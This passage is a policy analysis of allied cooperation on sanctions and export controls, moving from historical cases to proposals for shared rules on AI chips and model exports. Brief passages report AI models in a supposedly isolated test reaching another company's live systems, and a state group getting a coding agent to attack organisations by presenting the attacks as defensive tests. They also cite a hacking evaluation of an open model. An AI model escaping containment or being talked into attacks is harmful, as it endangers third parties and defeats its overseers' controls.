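The pipeline dispute fits this quite well. American companies lobbied hard against the sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. Martin took this as a sign that Congress would not have backed a trade war with Europe, so the Europeans had less to fear. Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions official whose history draws on Martin's book, writes in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019) that State Department officials also tried to get the allies to tighten credit to the Soviet Union in return for American restraint on the pipeline. France, which wanted American help in supporting the franc, agreed to push for the credit limits, but Reagan issued the June order anyway. Nephew lists Washington's failure to show that it would bear costs itself among the mistakes of 1982.

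A shared view of the stakes could also explain the correlation. A government accepts high costs when it thinks a great deal is at stake, and its allies may join because they think so too, not because of the costs. Martin's cost variable can't distinguish between these explanations because it records the strategy the leader chose, not the political damage that retreating would do. Her estimates of how many countries would join were also very imprecise, and the range around each one included a single country.

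Rewards might partly replace threats in keeping allies together. *The value of coalitions*, an economic simulation of the sanctions on Iran and Russia, finds that the losses fall disproportionately on small countries close to the target. To even out the losses, it estimates, coalition members would have to transfer $2.9 billion among themselves in the Iranian case and $4.9 billion in the Russian one, and Washington would pay the largest share. Those are modest sums for a coalition of rich countries, but the United States has rarely offered its allies anything comparable for lost technology sales. In the chip disputes the losses are even more concentrated, with much of them falling on one Dutch company.

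### Keeping them in

Martin asked who joins sanctions. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, asked whether the target gives way once others have joined. He started from earlier statistical tests, in which sanctions with more international support did no better than those with less, and sometimes did worse. Support was also rare. In his 110 episodes from 1914 to 1990, the leading country got no cooperation in 55 per cent and significant cooperation in only 9 per cent.

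Drezner tested three explanations, and the evidence favoured the one that coalitions fall apart after they have formed. He found little support for the other two, which were that countries seek allies mainly for disputes in which the target was never going to concede, and that allies unite around a principle too rigid to allow compromise with the target.

When President Carter imposed a grain embargo on the Soviet Union in 1980, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to replace the lost American sales. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina abandoned its promise. Australia and Canada then sold more as well. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year.

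An international organisation can make this less likely by compensating wavering members, reassuring each member that the others are holding firm, and giving politicians an excuse to resist their own exporters. CoCom did the last two but had no money to compensate members.

Drezner's regression estimates how much the target concedes. Compared with a country acting alone, a large coalition without an organisation scores about 1.8 points lower, and the same coalition with one scores about 0.5 points higher. The units mean little, and one of the estimates behind the second figure is very imprecise. Still, on these numbers a loose coalition reduces concessions much more than an organised one increases them. Smuggling doesn't seem to explain why loose coalitions do worse, because large ones cost their targets nearly as much as organised ones do, 3.3 per cent of national income against 3.7. Drezner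 concludes that the target expects a loose coalition to break up and waits.

This applies only partly to export controls. Drezner measured concessions, whereas a control on lithography machines works by denying China the machines, whether or not Beijing concedes anything. A loose coalition can do that for as long as it lasts. But the danger of members drifting away is the same, and the 2023 chip deal has no organisation supporting it.

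Later researchers have also challenged the finding that multilateral sanctions succeed less often than unilateral ones. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan repeated the tests with a newer and more comprehensive set of cases. According to PoliSciData's summary, one explanation they compared was that success depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an institution is involved. They found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. The claim that loose coalitions are worse than none therefore rests on older data, while the case for institutions has held up better.

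### Chokepoints, and how long they last

Martin and Drezner say little about governments that can reach foreign companies without anyone's consent. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where that power comes from. Networks for payments, data and some manufactured goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that everybody else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Farrell and Newman call the ability to cut others off the chokepoint effect.

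Besides having the hub on its territory, a state needs domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. The EU had SWIFT, the bank messaging network, on its territory, but rarely used it because the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. Farrell and Newman thought that Washington could spy on the internet but lacked the institutions to make American internet companies cut other people off. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one letter, on doubtful legal authority, that did roughly this to foreign users of two AI models, so institutions can evidently change faster than networks.

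Farrell and Newman also expected overuse to drive other countries out, since states stay in a network only while staying is less of a burden than leaving. They did not say how soon this would happen. European satellite makers had found substitutes for many American parts within a few years, but European banks still had no substitute for the dollar eight years after the 2018 sanctions on Iran.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025) make the strongest criticism in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with the controls on China. They accept that a few friendly countries dominate the technology in both cases, but they think three other conditions are worse now. China threatens the Netherlands much less directly than the Soviet Union did. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. And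 CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government at a time, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. They therefore expect chokepoints to work best early on, before the target adapts and the coalition weakens.

That seems broadly right, although one of the examples is weak. The order dates don't support blaming export controls for the whole fall in the American share of the satellite market.

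Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, ask whether a great power should threaten foreign firms or their government, a question the others leave open. In their model, each firm is too small to consider how giving in affects the others. If many firms use a Chinese technology that becomes more useful as more firms adopt it, each firm that drops the technology makes it less attractive to the rest. Washington can exploit this by approaching the firms separately. A government would consider their combined loss and resist harder.

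Threatening the government, by contrast, lets Washington use its power over one industry to change another. In 1987 it could hurt Toshiba's sales of televisions and computers, but it wanted stricter licensing of machine tools, which only the Japanese government could impose. In the model, Washington is more likely to threaten the government when the conduct it wants to stop does the United States more harm, and to threaten companies when it already has enough power over the ones responsible.

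The model explains Iran in 2018 fairly well, since each bank considered only its own dollar accounts. It fits ASML less well, even though Clayton and colleagues open with that company, because ASML has hardly any competitors that Washington could use as leverage against it. The model also assumes that the foreign government does nothing in advance to protect its firms. This assumption excludes blocking statutes, but in 1982 the governments' intervention decided the outcome.

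### An ally's arithmetic

Suppose an allied country would lose sales worth 9 units a year by obeying an American control. If it refuses, it faces a 0.3 chance each year of an American penalty worth 20 units. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 20 = 6 units a year, which is less than 9, so the ally refuses.

If the ally also thinks the control makes it safer, and values that at 4 a year, the net cost of complying falls to 9 − 4 = 5. That is less than the expected penalty of 6, so the ally complies. Washington could get the same result without a shared view by raising the chance of a penalty to 0.6, which would make the expected penalty 12, more than the full compliance cost of 9.

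| Chance of a penalty | Security gain from complying | Net cost of complying | Expected cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 9 | 6 | Refuse |
| 0.3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Comply |
| 0.3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | Refuse |
| 0.6 | 0 | 9 | 12 | Comply |

The two compliant allies behave differently later. Suppose each can replace all its American inputs for a single payment of 25, after which Washington can no longer penalise it. The ally that complied out of fear would regain sales of 9 a year and recover its investment in about 2.8 years. The ally that shares the American view would regain the same sales but lose the security, for a net gain of 5 a year, so it would need five years. The first ally therefore has a much stronger reason to build the substitutes, and once it has them, Washington can't use the same threat to make it comply with new controls.

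The third row covers an ally that agrees with the aim but doubts that the control will last. It may fear that another supplier will cheat, or that Washington will trade the control away in talks with the target. If it sees only an even chance of getting the gain of 4, it values that gain at 2 and refuses. Complying makes sense only if it is at least three-quarters sure that the control will hold. Reassurance of the kind Drezner describes can therefore matter as much as a bigger threat.

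This reasoning leaves out interest and the years that replacement takes. It also treats the ally as a single decision-maker, when in practice one company loses the sales and the whole country gains the security. The threat works for much longer when an input has no substitute at any realistic price, which is why dollars and advanced chips have given Washington more lasting leverage than satellite parts did.

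### The hardest case for each condition

The Toshiba case and the 2023 chip deal are the best evidence that pressure works on governments as well as companies, and that allies don't converge only when persuaded. In the Toshiba case, Japan reopened its investigation because Washington asked. On the chip deal, a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress", with American extraterritorial controls in the background.

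But both governments had already accepted part of the rule, Japan through CoCom and the Netherlands by withholding EUV machines from China. Pressure made them go further and faster. Malaysia came closest to converging under pressure alone when it adopted a narrow permit requirement for American AI chips, but it still faced American restrictions.

The 2018 sanctions on Iran are the hardest case for the claim that a shared view is essential. European governments opposed the sanctions, but European companies left Iran anyway. If Washington only wanted to cut trade, it succeeded. Nephew warned in 2019 that European compliance was brittle because America's economic predominance would probably not last. That predominance has lasted so far, and in 2026 the International Criminal Court still had good reason to fear that European banks would obey American sanctions.

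A common enemy is not enough either, because allies also need to agree about the item being controlled. NATO governments had a common enemy in 1982 and still disagreed about turbines, and CoCom's members argued for decades about computers but seldom about munitions.

Encryption fits Martin's argument poorly. Both of her conditions were at least roughly met, since American software companies bore most of the cost of the controls and Washington worked through two international bodies. Yet the agreement was partial and short-lived, because controlling code that anyone could copy gave an ally very little security. There was also plenty of consultation, so the case counts against relying on that too.

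Foreign availability depends partly on what allies decide. If France had joined the pipeline embargo, the Soviet Union would have found turbine parts much harder to replace. No government could have limited the supply of encryption in this way, because it could be copied. Washington should worry most about availability when the alternative supplier is outside the alliance or the product can be copied. In other cases, it should focus on persuading allies.

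American inconsistency has not stopped allies from joining export controls. The United States asked CoCom for more exceptions than any other member in 1977, and it had overlooked breaches before it punished Toshiba for one. Inconsistency may matter more for whether allies stay. The Dutch agreed to the chip deal before Washington suspended the affiliates rule in talks with Beijing and let Nvidia sell China better chips. They have resisted the next request much harder, though other things had also changed by then, including how much Washington was asking for.

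### What ten cases can't settle

The table rates ten cases on seven conditions. Even if each rating were only yes or no, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the cases can cover at most ten. Leverage was high in every case of lasting convergence, so nobody can tell from these cases whether a shared view would have been enough without high leverage.

The choice of cases also makes allies look more quarrelsome than they are. People write about disputes, and few historians have described the thousands of CoCom decisions that nobody contested. Controls that were never imposed are missing too. Martin points out that when no country takes the lead, there is no sanction to put in a data set. Washington must also have dropped some controls because it expected allies to refuse.

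The cases are also not independent, because they involve one leading country and many of the same allies, and officials learned from the earlier disputes. Hindsight affects the ratings too, since it is easy to decide that allies shared a view of the threat once they have acted on it. Shambaugh's *States, Firms, and Power* analyses 66 sanction episodes since 1949 and includes detailed studies of American pressure on foreign companies. That sample is a better basis for separating what companies do from what governments do, though it ends well before the controls on China.

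### Which conditions matter most

Agreement about the particular item probably matters most for lasting convergence. The scarcity of other suppliers comes next, because allies have little reason to give up sales that somebody else will make. The third factor is the belief that the other members, including the United States, will keep to the bargain. Leverage mainly affects how quickly governments act and whether companies obey in the meantime. Consultation helps when it changes one of these things, but has achieved little on its own.

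The MATCH Act may soon test this ranking. Washington has great leverage over ASML, but the Dutch government doesn't accept the American case for controls on older machines and maintenance. If the act passes, ASML will probably obey while the Dutch government protests and tries to reduce its dependence, much as in 2018 but with fewer options. If the Dutch instead write matching controls under the deadline and are still enforcing them willingly in 2032, this ranking understates the effect of pressure.

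## Designs for shared rules on AI compute and model exports

By December 2026 the United States and its allies had signed declarations on AI supply chains and AI safety, but had no common list of AI items to control and no agreed procedure for cutting off access to a model. Lawyers, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed several designs for shared rules. The right design depends on the item, because a rule that works for lithography machines may be useless for a model that anyone can download.

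### What there is to control

| Item | Main suppliers | Whose agreement matters | What officials can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Dutch, Japanese and American companies | The Netherlands and Japan above all | Deliveries, spare parts, engineers' visits |
| AI chips | American designers, made in Taiwan | Taiwan, and countries that could resell them | The first sale, but little afterwards |
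| Rented computing power | Data centres in many countries | Every country with large data centres | The customer's stated identity |
| Closed model weights | A few American developers | Any country that hosts a copy | How well the company guards the file |
| Hosted access | The same developers | Nobody's, to cut it off | Account records |
| Published weights | Mainly Chinese developers, for the strongest models | China's, before publication | What the model can do |

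Chipmaking machines are the easiest of these to control jointly. They have few suppliers and need regular servicing, so officials can usually work out where a machine went.

AI chips are much harder to follow after the first sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls assume that officials can check who uses the chips after the sale, notice when a third country passes them on, and stop a banned company from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls don't give officials any of these abilities, so the United States needs help mostly from the countries where chips end up.

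For closed weights, an inspector can check how the developer guards the file, but nobody can prove that no one has ever copied it.

Allies have least influence over hosted access. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier models, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, a University of Surrey paper (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). But an American provider may not know who is really using its models. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations by presenting the attacks as tests of the organisations' defences. Washington doesn't need allies' permission to cut anyone off, but allied governments can help to spot such users.

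### Models that anyone can download

Model weights cannot be taken back once published, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American AI institutes published a joint test of its hacking ability. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven attempts in ten. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got weaker results from them. In another test, with 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, Kimi K3 never managed to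 run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times.

Kimi K3 was therefore clearly behind, but good enough to break into a weakly defended network occasionally. It is also fairly easy to run. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each they take up 2,800 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80, so

2,800 / 80 = 35 chips

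could hold the whole model, though running it well would take somewhat more. BIS's new rule on data centres starts at about 760 H100s. It may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it will hardly stop anyone from using this one.

Governments could instead restrict who uses Chinese open models. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering this, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The association accepted stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure when a company in an adversary country controls or remotely operates the model, but opposed them for an American firm that runs published weights on its own servers. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two leading developers of closed models argued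 the opposite in Washington that week. All of these companies had a financial interest in the decision.

The association's distinction would be a sensible basis for an allied rule. A Chinese company can read what users send to its servers and can shut the service down, but it has no such control over a copy of its model running in Lyon. The copy may still have weak safeguards or hidden flaws, which is a reason to test it.

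Requiring a licence to publish American model weights would also raise a constitutional problem, much as the encryption controls did. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

### A new CoCom

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) proposed a new export control regime for a core group of "techno-democracies", arguing that the existing regimes could not deal with current security and human rights problems. *COCOM 2.0* (Bhandari, 2024) explored a similar regime as a way for Washington, its allies and technology companies to find common ground. China-US Focus questioned whether a CoCom-style system was feasible given the size of China's economy. CEPA, a Washington think tank, adds that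 even Wassenaar dates from a time when conditions favored cooperation under American leadership.

A smaller version would ask allies to give up less. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a group made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The group would start with chipmaking machines and later cover the rest of the chip supply chain. The article supports the STRIDE Act, a bill that would require the State Department to seek shared objectives with allies on machines, materials, design software and skilled staff. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026 together with the MATCH Act, which the article recommends keeping as a threat while the United States seeks agreement with allies.

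Membership would be voluntary, but the proposal has no voting rule. If every new control needed unanimity, the Dutch could block one as Russia does at Wassenaar. If a majority could decide, five governments could ban the sale of a machine that only the sixth makes. A compromise would be to require unanimity for the list, then ask any member that wants to approve a sale another member has refused to consult that member first. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, has a policy of this kind.

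The United States would offer allies better trade terms in return for adopting its export rules. Article 5.2 of its trade agreement with Taiwan requires Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations in exchange for better access to the American market. Just Security suggests similar agreements with others. But if all six countries adopted such a rule, a Japanese machine containing Dutch and Taiwanese technology could need several licences, unless the members agreed to accept one another's.

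The Dutch government objects to American jurisdiction over Dutch chipmaking machines and fears Chinese retaliation. In April 2026 China issued regulations that let it bar companies operating there from complying with foreign extraterritorial rules it considers unjustified, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law. Just Security argues that if the Dutch adopted the controls themselves, China would have no extraterritorial rule to object to, and the Netherlands would be asserting its sovereignty.

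That deals with the new Chinese regulations but not with retaliation in general. China stopped Nexperia's exports even though the Dutch government had acted under Dutch law. An ally that adopts a control voluntarily still needs to know who will help if China cuts off its minerals or chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a much wider system, in which a new council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would decide which AI chips to control, who could buy them and how many. National agencies would issue the licences. What the council could do would depend largely on its parent body. Under the G7 it would resemble CoCom, while under the United Nations it would include China, which would have little reason to approve limits aimed at itself. China might accept limits that applied to everyone, but the United States would then have to accept them too.

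### Licence exemptions for matching controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a simpler method in September 2024, imposing worldwide controls on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment, technology for a new type of transistor (gate-all-around), and machines that print metal parts. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), its foreign partners already broadly agreed on the technical details. Several had announced or adopted their own controls.

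The rule came with a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a table showing which countries have equivalent controls on each item. Companies can send an item to and among the countries listed for it without individual licences, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. For example, a Californian company that needed a licence to sell a quantum computer part to a laboratory in Copenhagen would stop needing one when BIS added Denmark to the table for that part. BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan for some items on 17 September, 12 days after announcing the rule, according to its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

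Another law firm, Dorsey, thought the exception might signal a turn away from the traditional regimes and towards smaller groups of willing allies. BIS alone decides whether a foreign control is equivalent, without a committee or a vote. Each ally gives up some sales, and in return its companies can trade more easily with the other countries in the table. The December 2024 exemption for chipmaking tools rewarded allies differently, by freeing their toolmakers from a new American claim of jurisdiction over their products.

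The arrangement's main weakness is that a country can copy the American list and then approve nearly every application. BIS can also change the table whenever it likes. The advantages are that the arrangement needs no treaty and each government acts under its own law.

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that U.S. allies often lack equivalents of the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule, but can generally control at least some advanced chips and equipment outside the multilateral lists. It concluded that enforcement capacity and willingness matter as well as legal powers. According to a separate CSIS analysis, the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control items outside the Wassenaar list on their own. This seems inconsistent with the chipmaking controls both adopted in 2023. They may want other countries to join them more for political than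 legal reasons.

A matching control on AI chips would have to cover resale and the customers of local data centres. If BIS had published what it would accept as equivalent, Malaysia would at least have known what its chip permits lacked.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American coalition on AI supply chains, has many more members than any of these designs would need, but its members have promised much less than the designs would require. The United States launched it on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended as guests. The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

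Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told the Indian news agency IANS that by then Pax Silica had 24 members and 35 countries had signed a joint statement on AI (*AI security*, 2026). The statement is about domestic regulation. Its signatories prefer pro-growth policies to strict rules on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

On 15 November ten governments went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on a broad definition of sensitive technology that includes software, materials, components and know-how, and planned five working groups, including one on technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration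 as political cooperation, without the legal obligations of a treaty.

The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, but reported that some EU governments feared the broad American wording would restrict their technology policy and regulation. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying the report, points out that the signatories have no common control list and no binding restrictions on exports to China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group "an exclusive small circle". Some Indian commentators also saw it as a club that could enforce chokepoints, although Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the State Department always presented it as more about AI than chips.

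Helberg responds to such worries by saying that Pax Silica is flexible and that members can help shape it. But this flexibility also means that membership doesn't protect anyone from American controls. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration only days before the new American licence requirements for chips sent there took effect.

The coalition has little money to share. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama award.

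Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States has to offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. The Pax Silica fund was not set up for that, and it is far too small. Even if ASML received the fund's entire $250 million, that would cover less than 3 per cent of the $9 billion in sales that the MATCH Act may put at risk.

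### Security standards and inspections

Governments could agree on how data centres must protect chips instead of limiting how many a country can buy. A common standard might require operators to check their customers, keep records of very large jobs and guard any model weights on their servers. A data centre in Warsaw that met the standard would get the same treatment as one in Frankfurt.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the idea furthest, borrowing from the nuclear system, in which an international agency inspects civilian reactors. Governments would regulate their own frontier developers, an International AI Agency would provide oversight, and a Secure Chips Agreement would build on today's export controls. The agency's assurances would help countries keep trading advanced chips, so buyers would benefit from accepting inspectors.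 The national caps in the Diffusion Rule offered them no such benefit.

Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, however, because a data centre can pass an inspection in March and rent its chips to a banned company in April. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes using the chips themselves to help verify compliance. A chip could, for example, report its approximate location. That would help to catch smugglers, but after June 2026 an allied government may reasonably ask whether an American chip that reports its location could also shut itself down. Allies would probably want to examine the design and share control of the reports.

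American companies would need to meet the standard too, because inspections that covered only foreign data centres would miss failures at American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a supposedly isolated test, had reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger comes from failures like this in how companies deploy and contain their models.

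### Guaranteed access to frontier models

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. The United States could promise to warn allied governments before it restricts a model, explain the danger to them, and treat their vetted banks, hospitals and cyber agencies like American ones. In an emergency, it could act first and consult within a few days. Under such terms, Fable 5 would probably still have gone offline on 12 June 2026, but approved British and German organisations could have regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, when the American ones did.

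Washington would keep the final decision, and allies could contribute by testing models and reporting attacks. Washington might also set conditions for smaller allies, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the United Arab Emirates accepted as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

A president can break the promise, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge. They give the example of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments paid for their own system, Galileo, although they had been American allies for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI guarantees to be even less believable, because private companies with their own shareholders and creditors run the models.

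A guarantee could still be useful without being completely reliable. Allied officials would know whom to call, and a president who ignored the procedure would be breaking a written commitment. The two governments could make the guarantee firmer by keeping a copy of the weights in an allied data centre under joint guard, but spies would then have another place to steal them from.

### Europe's case for its own models

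If guarantees can fail, Europe has a reason to build an AI model it controls. Even a model weaker than the American ones would reduce the harm from an American cut-off and give European negotiators a better alternative to accepting Washington's terms.

Matching the best American models would be extremely expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. The EU plans several "gigafactories" of about that size, while Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has some 550,000 chips at a single site. European industrial electricity costs about twice as much as American, and the chips would still come from American designers. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a Center for a New American Security index in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually American. A European data centre full of Nvidia chips can keep running through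 an order like the one in June, but Washington could still restrict the chips it needs to expand.

It is more realistic for a country to run open or licensed models as a fallback for its government and critical infrastructure, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, reducing it to an eighth after two years. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, because Washington might later restrict the sites that distribute them.

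This fallback would handle routine work such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code. It would be less useful against an attacker with a newer model, so European governments would still want access to American models. Also, the best open models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next generation.

### Joint testing

The test of Kimi K3 is a good example of what national AI institutes can do together. British and American officials published a shared estimate of the model's danger within a week of its release. Such tests can help allies agree on how dangerous a particular model is before they discuss controls. Open models are the easiest to test jointly, because no government or company can deny an institute access once the weights are public.

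Closed models are harder for the institutes because they need cooperation from the developers and, in practice, from Washington. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, but not the United States. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

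The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and they recognise a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national institutes. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to improve warnings about serious incidents. The developers also promised a way to shut down models under their control, including during training.

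The declaration has no voting rule or budget, and nobody can use it to delay a release. Under it, developers will support independent testing "where appropriate", in line with existing arrangements. That commitment would not have helped the British institute in September 2026, when the White House reportedly put American reviews first.

Washington could keep that priority and still let a few cleared British testers work alongside American ones, without sending the model abroad. Such an agreement would require little, and both governments would have the test results when they decided whether to restrict a model.

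### Washington's freedom to act alone

American officials have good reasons not to give up unilateral controls altogether. Waiting for allies can give China time to stockpile, as it did before the 2023 Dutch rules. A committee that needs unanimity can also deadlock, as Wassenaar has. And if allies knew Washington could never act without them, some might hold out for a better offer.

But the same freedom makes every American promise less credible. Time limits could reduce the problem. Under a chipmaking agreement, any member could call a 60-day freeze on shipments of a particular machine, and all members would apply it on the same day. Such a freeze would have removed most of the opportunity to stockpile in 2023 if the members had used the 60 days to write their rules. For hosted models, the United States could suspend access on its own for a week or two, but would need to give its allies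 evidence before extending the suspension.

Time limits would not work for published weights, and they would not bind a president determined to ignore them. But an agreement could release allies from their matching controls if Washington broke the limit. American officials would then have to weigh the benefit of acting alone against the loss of Dutch and Japanese export controls, which they cannot easily replace.
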